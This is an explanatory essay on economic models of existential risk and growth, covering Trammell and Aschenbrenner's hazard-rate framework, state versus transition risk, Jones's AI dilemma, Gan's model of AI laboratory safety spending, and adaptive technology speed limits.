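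When consumption grows without bound, giving up another percent of it eventually reduces welfare by almost nothing, so the planner drives the hazard rate to zero. Survival also requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. If the policy elasticity is bounded, consumption must grow faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), which is the square of time when γ is 1.5 and the tenth power of time when γ is 1.1. Steady exponential growth eventually meets even the latter condition.

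In this model, it is usually a bad sign when consumption stops growing. If the hazard function is δ = δ̄Ax, with α and β both equal to 1, the hazard rate is proportional to consumption. With the simulation's other parameters, the planner then stops consumption from growing beyond about 24, less than three times its level in year 75. The hazard rate stays at about 0.29% a year permanently, so a catastrophe eventually happens.

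A lower discount rate makes such a halt more likely, because it raises R(C) wherever R(C) is positive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore see some room in their framework for calls to end growth. A very patient planner may restrict the use of new technologies so tightly that consumption stops rising, even while the technologies continue to advance.

### The same logic in the economics of pollution

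Much of this reasoning comes from research on pollution. In Stokey's model, as Brock and Taylor describe it, a planner chooses how cleanly to produce by setting a variable z between 0 and 1. Potential output is F, actual output is Fz, and emissions are Fz^β, with β greater than 1. This is the basic hazard function with α equal to 1 and emissions in place of the hazard rate. Stokey found that emissions fall in the long run if and only if γ is greater than 1. Her planner does nothing about pollution at first and then cuts it sharply.

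A lake can recover after pollution peaks, but nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the whole area under the hazard curve matters, including the part before the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add to Stokey's analysis by solving for the best path of a hazard rate and finding the conditions under which the probability of a catastrophe stays below 1. They say the earlier pollution papers did neither.

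Brock and Taylor (2003), in *The Kindergarten Rule of Sustainable Growth*, object to relying so heavily on γ. They quote the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that requiring γ to exceed 1 "seems particularly strong" and noted that it leads to odd behaviour in some macroeconomic models. Brock and Taylor add that it implies that demand for a clean environment rises very fast with income, and they cite survey and house-price studies that do not support so strong an effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, think macroeconomic evidence favours values above 1.

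In the Kindergarten model, each firm faces a rising cost per unit of pollution as it removes more. But firms learn from one another, so cleaning becomes more productive as society does more of it, which keeps the unit cost constant for the economy as a whole. If each unit of output spent on cleaning removes the pollution from 20 units of production, then 5% of output is enough to remove all of it, however large the economy grows. Society does no cleaning while it is poor, because it values additional capital more than cleaner air. Once it starts, pollution can fall without cleaning taking an ever-larger share of output, even if γ does not exceed 1.

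If safety technology improved in the same way, wealth might still determine when a society starts to protect itself, but most later reductions in risk would come from better safety technology. The simulated planner relies entirely on sacrifice, so it would be a poor guide to how such a society would behave.

A danger can rise and then fall without any tightening of policy. In their Green Solow model, Brock and Taylor hold fixed the share of output spent on pollution control. The economy grows quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches its long-run path, while cleaning methods improve at a steady rate. Nature also removes more pollution once more has built up. Pollution therefore rises and then falls, whether society spends 0.5% or 10% of output on controlling it. So evidence that some danger rose and then fell would not show that people chose more safety because they were richer.

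### Catastrophes that wealth does not make worse

The wealth effect also depends on what a catastrophe destroys. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that each cut consumption by a random percentage and strike at a constant average rate. They measure willingness to pay as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to prevent them. With the same kind of utility function that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, this share does not change as society gets richer.

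One of their examples has two periods and a γ of 2. A catastrophe will halve consumption in the later period, and people would give up 33% of their consumption in both periods to prevent it. They would still give up 33% if everyone were twice as rich. The loss would be larger in absolute terms, but people with this utility function judge a proportional loss the same way at every level of wealth.

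Extinction is different because it is equivalent to cutting people's consumption to a fixed level, which is 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. That is a loss of 89% for people who consume 9 units and more than 99% for people who consume 149. As people grow richer, extinction becomes equivalent to a larger percentage cut, so they will give up a larger share of consumption to avoid it.

Other background dangers also have opposite effects in the two models. In Martin and Pindyck's example, people would give up 40% instead of 33% to prevent one catastrophe if a second one like it were coming, because the second would leave them poorer and make their remaining consumption more valuable. If the second danger were extinction, it would shorten the expected future and lower v. A planner facing several unavoidable extinction threats therefore has less reason to spend on preventing another.

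In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) extend their approach to disasters that kill people, and find that society should be willing to give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner group this paper with the earlier one because it converts deaths into an equivalent percentage cut in consumption. A society can thus be willing to give up a large share of its consumption for safety without that share rising as it gets richer.

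The argument that wealth leads to more safety depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death staying fixed. If people's standards rose with technology, a life their grandparents enjoyed might come to seem barely worth living. Extinction would then no longer be equivalent to an ever larger percentage loss of consumption as society grew richer, and a richer society would have little more reason to protect itself than a poorer one.

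## The view that faster growth lowers total risk

On the planner's simulated path, the hazard rate keeps rising for another 25 years before it starts to fall. In a 2020 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner argued for faster growth even though the hazard rate rises at first. He argued that faster growth moves society through the whole rise and fall of the hazard rate sooner, which shrinks the area under the curve and so lowers total risk.

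His argument concerns state risk: the sooner society moves on from a dangerous level of technology, the less risk it runs there.

### Adding up risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the argument precise by adding up risk over technology levels instead of over time. They begin with a hazard rate that depends only on technology. Technology always advances, and without limit, so society passes through each level exactly once. Let Ȧ be the speed of development, meaning the amount by which A rises per year. Crossing a narrow band of technology of width dA takes dA/Ȧ years, and the risk in that band is the hazard rate times the number of years. Therefore

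X = ∫₀^∞ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ(A) dA

where the second integral runs from today's technology level upward, and Ȧ(A) is the speed of development when technology reaches A. Doubling the speed at some level halves the risk at that level and leaves the risk at every other level unchanged.

Suppose a society has to pass through three stages of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05% a year, before it reaches complete safety. A slow society spends 50 years in each stage and a fast one spends 25. The table shows how much risk each society has accumulated.

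| Years from now | Cumulative risk, slow society | Cumulative risk, fast society |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 75 | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| 150 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

The fast society has a 92% chance of reaching safety and the slow one 84%. Yet from year 25 until about year 67, the fast society has the worse survival record. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as a possible "illusion of risky growth". They add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. In the usual debate, by contrast, the people most worried about the distant future are often the ones who want to slow down.

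Faster growth lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount of it, and catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make cumulative risk finite. For example, suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t and cumulative risk is infinite. If A grows like t² instead, the hazard rate falls like 1/t² and cumulative risk is finite. Doubling the speed of growth at every level of technology would not help, because half of an infinite total is still infinite.

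Acceleration never lowers the chance of surviving forever, and it raises that chance if it is above zero. This holds only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. If safety policy follows a fixed calendar, for instance, faster technology can raise cumulative risk.

### What a responsive policy adds

When γ is above 1, the planner's behaviour gives a reason to expect later technology to be safer, which this argument alone does not show. If the planner's choice of x depends only on the technology level, the hazard rate is again a function of technology alone, and the same integral applies. Faster growth then makes society rich and cautious sooner.

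The prospect of faster growth can also lead the planner to tighten policy in advance, but this effect is fairly small in the simulation. Even if better prospects raised the value of civilization at the peak to its upper limit, the hazard rate at that technology level would fall by only about 22%.

Spending less time at each technology level matters more. Permanently doubling the growth rate from year 75 would halve the remaining cumulative risk even if policy at each level stayed the same. The chance of surviving forever would rise from 65% to about 81%, or higher if policy tightened.

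### Brief booms, permanent jumps and faster growth

Three changes that all raise the level of technology in the short run can have quite different effects on cumulative risk. The table shows the effect of making each change in year 75 of the simulation, assuming a hazard rate of 0.1% a year at that point.

| Change in technology | Effect on cumulative risk | Effect on the chance of surviving forever |
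|---|---|---|
| 22% higher for ten years, then back to the old path | +0.002 | −0.2 percentage points |
| Immediate 22% jump, then 2% growth as before | −0.011 | +0.7 percentage points |
| 4% growth for ten years, then 2% as before | −0.012 | +0.8 percentage points |

The permanent jump is an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). At 2% growth, technology takes ten years to rise by 22%, so the jump amounts to a leap ten years forward. Society skips the risk it would have run between years 75 and 85. Because the hazard rate rises by 2% a year over that period, the change in cumulative risk is

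ΔX = −0.001 · ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = −0.05 · (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ −0.011

The leap therefore raises the probability of survival from 65% to 65.7%, a factor of about 1.011. People alive at the time would notice only that the hazard rate had suddenly risen from 0.100% to 0.122% a year.

A leap forward helps most when it skips the most dangerous years. The same ten-year leap would add less than 0.2 percentage points in year 0, but about 1.2 points at the peak.

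During a brief boom, society lives through the same ten years with better technology and then returns to where it would have been anyway, so it does not skip any dangerous years. The boom raises cumulative risk if it comes before the planner starts making sacrifices for safety, but lowers it if it comes after the hazard rate has peaked.

A permanent jump in technology lowers cumulative risk when technology grows at a steady percentage rate, but can otherwise raise it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a society whose technology nearly stands still for a very long time before growth takes off. Suppose the standstill lasts 500 years at a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, and policy does not respond. A 22% jump at the start raises the hazard rate to 0.061% for all 500 years. When growth resumes, society is ten years ahead, but the jump has added about ten times as much risk as it removes,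 because society spent the standstill at a more dangerous level of technology that it would otherwise have passed through quickly.

Faster growth avoids this problem as long as society does not slow down at any later technology level. In a year at double speed, society completes two years of development, which saves roughly one year of exposure. In their appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that acceleration lowers any finite cumulative risk under the much broader class of hazard functions described earlier, again when γ is above 1.

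### Why stagnation makes catastrophe certain

If technology stops advancing for good, people stop getting richer and the planner has no reason to keep tightening policy. The hazard rate then stays constant, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks" (December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a 2026 business blog post).

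Returning to an earlier level of technology would not reduce risk for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If the world were set back often enough, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

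Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, but it can take a long time. If the simulated society stopped advancing in year 75, it would be more likely to have survived than the growing society for about the next 280 years. After 1,000 years, however, its chance of survival would be about 34%, compared with about 65% for the growing society. A ten-year pause in growth from year 75 would do much less damage, adding about 0.01 to cumulative risk and lowering the chance of surviving forever by about 0.6 percentage points.

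Growth that slows down too much also makes catastrophe certain. If technology grows like t^k, its growth rate is k/t, which falls towards zero. On the planner's path with γ above 1, survival is possible only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

The 2024 draft prints α − β instead of β − α, which would make the threshold negative. With the simulation's parameters, the threshold is 5, so a society can survive forever if its technology grows like t⁶ but not if it grows like t⁴. Even with t⁶, the growth rate falls to 0.6% a year by year 1,000. If γ were 1.1, the exponent k would have to be above 21.

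### When faster growth shortens life expectancy

When γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth, but faster growth can make it happen thousands of years sooner. If γ is 0.5 and the other parameters are the same as in the simulation, a society that stopped at the 1949 level of technology would face a hazard rate of 0.024% a year and last more than 4,000 years on average. A growing society would end up with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and, from then on, last another 200 years on average.

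Aschenbrenner shared an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, under the username leopold. Benjamin Todd asked whether the expected number of lives mattered more than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner answered that futures in which humanity survives for a very long time seem dramatically more valuable than any in which catastrophe is inevitable, but that he wanted to think more about cases where a doomed civilization could have a fairly long future.

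### Is the peak too high to rush towards?

In the same thread, the commenter riceissa asked why faster growth did not make the hazard curve taller as well as narrower. If the danger comes from new discoveries, making them in fewer years should make each year more dangerous and leave the total about the same. The commenter compared this to walking or running a fixed distance in the rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but not if the drops hang motionless in the air.

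riceissa also imagined a 1,000-year halt to growth and expected the hazard rate to drop to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Ord's estimates imply about a 19% chance of a human-made existential catastrophe over the next century. After removing most of the risk from future technology, riceissa put the chance at between 0.3% and 4% if growth stopped immediately.

In May 2020 Trammell agreed that experiments can go wrong and that the model left this out. But he pointed out that Ord's figure covers a whole century, and that most of the risk comes from developments Ord expects later in it. He guessed that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the hazard rate is now 1% per century, stopping growth might therefore lower it only to about 0.8%. When riceissa asked about the 0.8%, Trammell explained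 that he was putting a number on "most".

Existing stockpiles make permanent stagnation unsafe, but the danger ahead may still be large. At a risk of 0.8% per century, a society that stopped growing would take about 2,600 years to accumulate as much risk as Ord's estimates imply for the next century. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion of the 2020 essay, similarly worried that stagnation might be better than continued growth if the hazard rate is low now but would rise to a very high peak, perhaps because of advanced AI.

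If society is going to cross the peak anyway, the integral implies that crossing it faster lowers state risk, however high the peak is. The height matters if society could stop permanently before the peak, because it would then have to choose between a possibly small chance of an unlimited future and a good chance of surviving for a few thousand more years.

The benefits of acceleration may also come too late. riceissa noticed that in the 2019 draft, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first 100 years. Alex HT, who defended much of the model in the thread, conceded that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits might never come.

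### When a pause can lower risk

Alex HT also suggested that the hazard rate could fall to zero during a halt if safety work continued. Gan models this possibility for an AI laboratory. In the main scenario, the laboratory takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

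If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes matters worse. A limit on research computing that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level. If safety research is productive, a short pause lowers cumulative risk when

m · H > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, H is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard while waiting. At the start of the scenario, the left side is about 0.119 and the right side only 0.002, so pausing is well worthwhile. After about month 16 it no longer is, because the current AI model is already dangerous and little of the risk remains to be prevented. The exact month depends on Gan's uncertain estimate of how productive safety research is.

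A pause can sometimes help even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits at a fairly safe level, so the laboratory later spends less time at the dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk during the wait but subtracts 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This benefit depends on the assumption that rapid development does not itself create much extra danger, which is also the weakest point in the case for acceleration.

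### Regulating the use of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) warn that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They note that one reaction to calls for heavy AI regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", could imply that regulation should never be strict (x should never be far below 1). They write that their paper gives no reason to believe this.

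## The view that developing new technology is itself the danger

Faster growth lowers state risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It may not lower transition risk at all, which is the danger that comes from making discoveries, because society makes the same discoveries whether they take ten years or a hundred. People who worry mainly about transition risk therefore tend to favour slowing or stopping development.

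### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white and stand for beneficial technologies, while grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, unless that civilization takes extraordinary precautions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that humanity has avoided black balls so far mostly through luck.

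Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, but wanted more research. This was a pure transition risk because the danger ended once the test had gone safely.

Bostrom also imagines that nuclear explosions had turned out to be easy, so that anyone could cause one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Discovering this would not have killed anyone, but the knowledge would have been a danger every day afterward, so this black ball would have created a state risk. The urn therefore covers both kinds of risk.

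Bostrom's idea of devastation is also broader than existential catastrophe. It includes the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. His argument about devastation could be right even if very few inventions threatened extinction.

### Research as Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones models research as a game of Russian roulette, in which new ideas bring prosperity but also a small chance of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) restate the model in their own terms. Suppose that raising technology by 1% always carries the same small risk, however long it takes. The number of such steps in a year is the growth rate of technology, so the hazard rate is

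δ = δ̄ · (growth rate of A) = δ̄ · Ȧ/A

If δ̄ is 0.1, each 1% improvement carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. At 2% growth the hazard rate is 0.2% a year, and at 10% growth it is 1% a year.

Adding up the hazard as technology rises from A₀ to A₁ gives

X = ∫ δ̄ · (Ȧ/A) dt = δ̄ · log(A₁/A₀)

In this result, each doubling of technology carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, whether the doubling takes seven years or seventy. This matches riceissa's example of motionless raindrops, in which a runner gets just as wet as a walker.

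Ten doublings reduce the chance of survival to one half, and take about 350 years at 2% growth or 70 years at 10%. If technology keeps advancing forever, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but a society that stops advancing faces no further risk.

The simple roulette model fits history badly. If technology has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for a long time, the model implies that the hazard rate has been roughly constant too. But hardly anyone thinks that research threatened humanity as much in 1850 as it does now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that to explain a rising hazard, the model must assume that each percentage increase in technology has become more dangerous.

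### When the planner stops

Suppose the planner in the roulette model can stop technology for good at any level, and has no other way to reduce risk. Raising technology by another 1% would increase consumption by 1% in every later year, which is worth 1% of A^(1−γ) a year. It would also bring a chance of δ̄% of losing all later utility, u(A) a year. The planner stops when the two are equal:

A^(1−γ) = δ̄ · u(A)

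For γ above 1, putting in the utility function and solving for A gives

A = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1))

With δ̄ at 0.1 and γ at 2, the planner stops growth when consumption reaches 11 times the level at which life is barely worth living. The multiple is 36 with γ at 1.5 and 4.6 with γ at 3. A higher γ means the value of extra consumption falls faster, so further growth stops being worth the danger sooner.

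The discount rate does not appear in the formula because both the gain from another step and the possible loss last forever, so a very patient planner stops at the same level as an impatient one. But under state risk, a more patient planner chooses much stricter policy.

If later steps are more dangerous, the planner stops earlier. Suppose the risk of a 1% improvement is 0.1% when A is 1 and rises in proportion to A. With γ at 2, the planner stops when A reaches 3.7 instead of 11.

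### Jones on artificial intelligence

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI to examine when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard Jones's model of AI risk as essentially equivalent to the roulette model.

A simplified version of Jones's calculation shows how much depends on γ. Suppose each year of AI development raises later consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from another year of development is then 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to continue. Growth also makes life more valuable, and it makes sense to stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

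| γ | Years of AI progress before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | ×55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | ×2.3 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | ×1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | ×1.3 | 2% |

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption when γ is 1, but stops after less than five years when γ is 2. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% of consumption from the start, and the planner would not develop AI at any value of γ.

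The top row uses logarithmic utility, as Jones did for the first of two models in a 2023 lecture summarized in Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones* (2025). It gives by far the highest acceptable risk, 33%. With γ at 1.5, the central estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the acceptable risk falls to 8%.

The newsletter article *AI acceleration* reports Jones's finding that even infinite wealth may not be worth the risk of extinction. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and people in rich countries may already be fairly close to it. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, people already have six-sevenths of the highest possible utility. They would therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of immediate extinction in return for unlimited wealth, if the alternative were to keep their present consumption forever.

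According to the same article, Jones finds that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer, because the extra years of life directly offset the years that extinction would take away. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year and discount the future at 2%. If AI halved their yearly chance of dying and left consumption unchanged, they would accept up to about a 28% chance of immediate extinction. This figure does not depend on γ, because the benefit is longer life rather than higher consumption.

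But this calculation counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and longer lives for the present generation would do little to make up for that. Someone who gives much weight to future people therefore has less reason to accept the gamble than someone who cares only about the living.

Other work finds cases in which stopping or waiting is best. In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a typical person would prefer that society never develop transformative AI. A forum post that extends Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, is about how long to pause before deploying AI. In August 2025, its author announced that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that the corrected code showed pauses to be worthwhile in some cases. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones later turned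 from whether to stop to how much to spend on making AI safer.

### How speed affects the danger of each discovery

The roulette model assumes that the speed of research does not affect how dangerous a discovery is. In practice, laboratories in a hurry may skip tests, and several new technologies arriving together may interact unexpectedly. On the other hand, researchers working on related problems at the same time may notice one another's mistakes.

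To allow for such effects, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add the speed of development, Ȧ, to their hazard function:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

The speed elasticity, ζ, is the percentage rise in the hazard rate from a 1% rise in the speed of development. If ζ is 0, the function describes pure state risk. The roulette model is the case where ζ is 1, α is −1 and policy does not change.

At speed Ȧ, crossing a narrow band of technology takes time proportional to 1/Ȧ. If policy stays the same, the hazard rate is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, so the risk in that band is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect on it if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and halves the time, so the risk in each band doubles.

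The planner stops permanently at a particular level of technology only if ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is 2, going ten times more slowly removes 90% of the risk of each discovery. Very slow progress then brings almost no danger per discovery, and the planner prefers it to stopping. If ζ is 0.5, going a hundred times faster removes 90% of the risk, and the planner prefers a sudden leap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the result that stagnation is best "knife-edge". If ζ differs even slightly from 1, the formula no longer gives a level at which to stop permanently, although it may still be a good guide to when further progress at ordinary speeds stops being worthwhile.

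If all the danger comes from developing new technology, stopping permanently is the safest choice, because the society never makes the more advanced discoveries. Slowing down only delays those discoveries. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a permanent halt would be safest and that a slowdown would raise the total risk.

### When safety measures protect many experiments

If people can also give up consumption for safety, faster development gives them a reason to do so, since it raises the hazard rate. When policy is already active, the planner responds to a brief acceleration by setting x in proportion to Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+γ−1)). The risk in each band of technology is then proportional to

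Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1)

The exponent is negative, so acceleration lowers cumulative risk, if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. The table shows the effect of briefly doubling the speed under these values.

| ζ | Risk per unit of technology, policy unchanged | Risk per unit of technology, planner responds | Planner's effect on consumption during the acceleration |
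|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×0.5 | ×0.5 | ×1 |
| 1 | ×1 | ×0.57 | ×0.76 |
| 2 | ×2 | ×0.66 | ×0.57 |
| 5 | ×16 | ×1 | ×0.25 |
| 6 | ×32 | ×1.15 | ×0.19 |

The last column shows how strict policy must be for the result to hold. When ζ is 5, a doubling of speed adds to cumulative risk unless people cut their consumption by three-quarters for as long as the acceleration lasts. The threshold remains 1 if the planner has not yet made any sacrifices for safety and the acceleration is too small to make the planner start.

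A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 when γ is 2 and to 2 when γ is 3. This is because a higher γ makes each further cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds less to a sudden rise in speed, even though a high γ also makes a society more cautious as it grows richer.

The threshold of 5 matters less than it seems because a growing society usually could not survive with ζ near it anyway. If technology grows at a steady percentage rate, Ȧ grows in proportion to A, so the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to technology is α + ζ. Survival without consumption falling towards zero is possible only if β exceeds that sum. With β at 2 and α at −1, as in the roulette model, ζ must be below 3. Since this is below the threshold of 5, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in every survivable case, as long as policy is active and responds as the planner would.

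The benefit depends heavily on safety measures that can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with two experiments, a ζ of 1 and a β of about 1. If scientists run the experiments one after the other, halving the risk of both means halving consumption for two periods. If they run them together, the same protection requires halving consumption for only one period. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is one such measure, because a single system can detect a leak from any of a hundred laboratories.

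Each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so doing two years of experiments in one year means buying twice as much equipment that year, and the acceleration saves nothing. It may even reduce safety, because one large sacrifice in a single year is more painful than two small ones in separate years, and society may choose to buy less protection for each experiment. For measures of this kind, the threshold should be much closer to 1.

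The assumption of shared protection leads to strange advice when taken to extremes. If ζ is 1 and the other parameters are unchanged, developing technology a thousand times faster would remove 99.6% of the risk of each discovery. People would live on about 6% of their usual consumption, but only for a thousandth of the time. When such a policy is available, the planner always prefers fast enough growth to stopping, even in the roulette model. No real government could protect a century's worth of experiments run in five weeks, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model is not a thorough study of growth and transition risk. They present it as evidence that policy can change the effect of speed, and expect that acceleration would still raise risk in other plausible models.

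### When both kinds of risk are present

Real technology probably creates both state and transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025) complain that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. In a passage of that version quoted by 2PM, they accept that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1). The growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk can then be finite, but it is still above zero if existing technology creates any danger.

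A simple illustration, which is not taken from their paper, shows why. Let existing technology create a hazard of s a year, and let development at a growth rate of g add c·g² a year. Doubling the growth rate then quadruples the hazard from development. Since a given percentage rise in technology takes a time proportional to 1/g, the risk per unit of technology is

(s + c·g²)/g = s/g + c·g

The first term falls as growth gets faster, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at

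g = √(s/c)

where the two kinds of risk are equal. Suppose s is 0.1% a year and c is 2.5, which makes 2% the safest growth rate.

| Growth rate | Years to double technology | Chance of catastrophe per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 13.7% |
| 1% | 69 | 8.3% |
| 2% | 35 | 6.7% |
| 4% | 17 | 8.3% |
| 8% | 9 | 13.7% |

In this example, the safest growth rate is 2%, and growing at half that rate is exactly as dangerous as growing at twice that rate. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to 2%, but beyond that society has to choose between higher consumption and lower cumulative risk.

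The safest growth rate depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If c were 0.1 instead of 2.5, the safest rate would rise from 2% to 10%. If existing technology were a hundred times safer, it would fall from 2% to 0.2%. People can therefore agree that the safest rate is above zero and still disagree about whether the world should speed up or slow down.

If s is zero, slower growth is always safer, and stopping is safest. If s is above zero, stopping forever makes catastrophe certain, but stopping can still be safer over a limited period. In the example, a society that stops for a century has a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in that time, compared with 18% for one that grows at 2%. Growth is safer in the long run only if it eventually reduces both s and c.

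Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, combines the two kinds of risk in a model of an AI laboratory. Part of the hazard accumulates every month that a capable AI model is in use. The rest, which Gan calls step risk, comes from training stronger models and does not depend on how fast the laboratory trains them. In the main scenario, each kind of risk makes up half of the hazard at full speed.

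With this mixture of risks, developing the same AI models more slowly prolongs exposure to the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. As with a pause, the delay helps mainly if safety researchers use the extra time well.

But the laboratory can do more safety research without slowing down, by taking computing power away from its customers. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period, and most of the extra safety research happens early. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed development did less than one percentage point better. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of slowing down, because it assumes that faster development does not make any single step more dangerous. If ζ were well above 1, slower development would also reduce the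 risk of each step.

### Learning before adoption

So far the planner has known how dangerous each technology is, but societies often have to decide before they know, which gives them another reason to wait. They can delay using a technology widely after inventing it, although this does not help if the danger comes from the discovery itself, as it might have with the first nuclear test.

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 200. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it immediately is worth 40 on average. If a year's research would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth about 76 at a 5% discount rate, because society gives up only a year of the benefits and avoids the harm.

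Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Gan, they find that a new technology should be adopted gradually when society learns about its risks over time.

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it, so they learn nothing by waiting and only delay the benefits. In a 2025 paper on learning about the harms of AI, the economist Joshua Gans finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption. In the example, society could introduce the technology at a tenth of its full scale for a year and expand it only if it proved harmless. This would be worth about 73, almost as much as waiting for research to show whether the technology is harmful.

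Such a trial works only if people can survive the harm that small-scale use reveals. When a chemical poisons a few workers, everyone else learns to avoid it. If an experiment could destroy civilization at any scale, people can learn from running it that it was safe, but nobody would be left to learn that it was dangerous.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it cannot reverse the decision. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or captures a disproportionate share of the gains.

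Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. As more evidence arrives, the regulator can raise the cap or leave it unchanged. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax.

The speed limit works well even though the regulator does not know what the firm knows. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, it will usually go as far as the limit allows. If it holds back, it probably has a reason to fear the technology, and its restraint protects society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns and however strongly it prefers risk. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit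 is the only one that the regulator will always have good reason to keep later, provided the number of technology levels is finite.

There is a case for speed limits even if fast development is no more dangerous in itself, because extra time lets people find out about a danger before they have committed themselves and may also let them reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through AI safety research or new vaccines.

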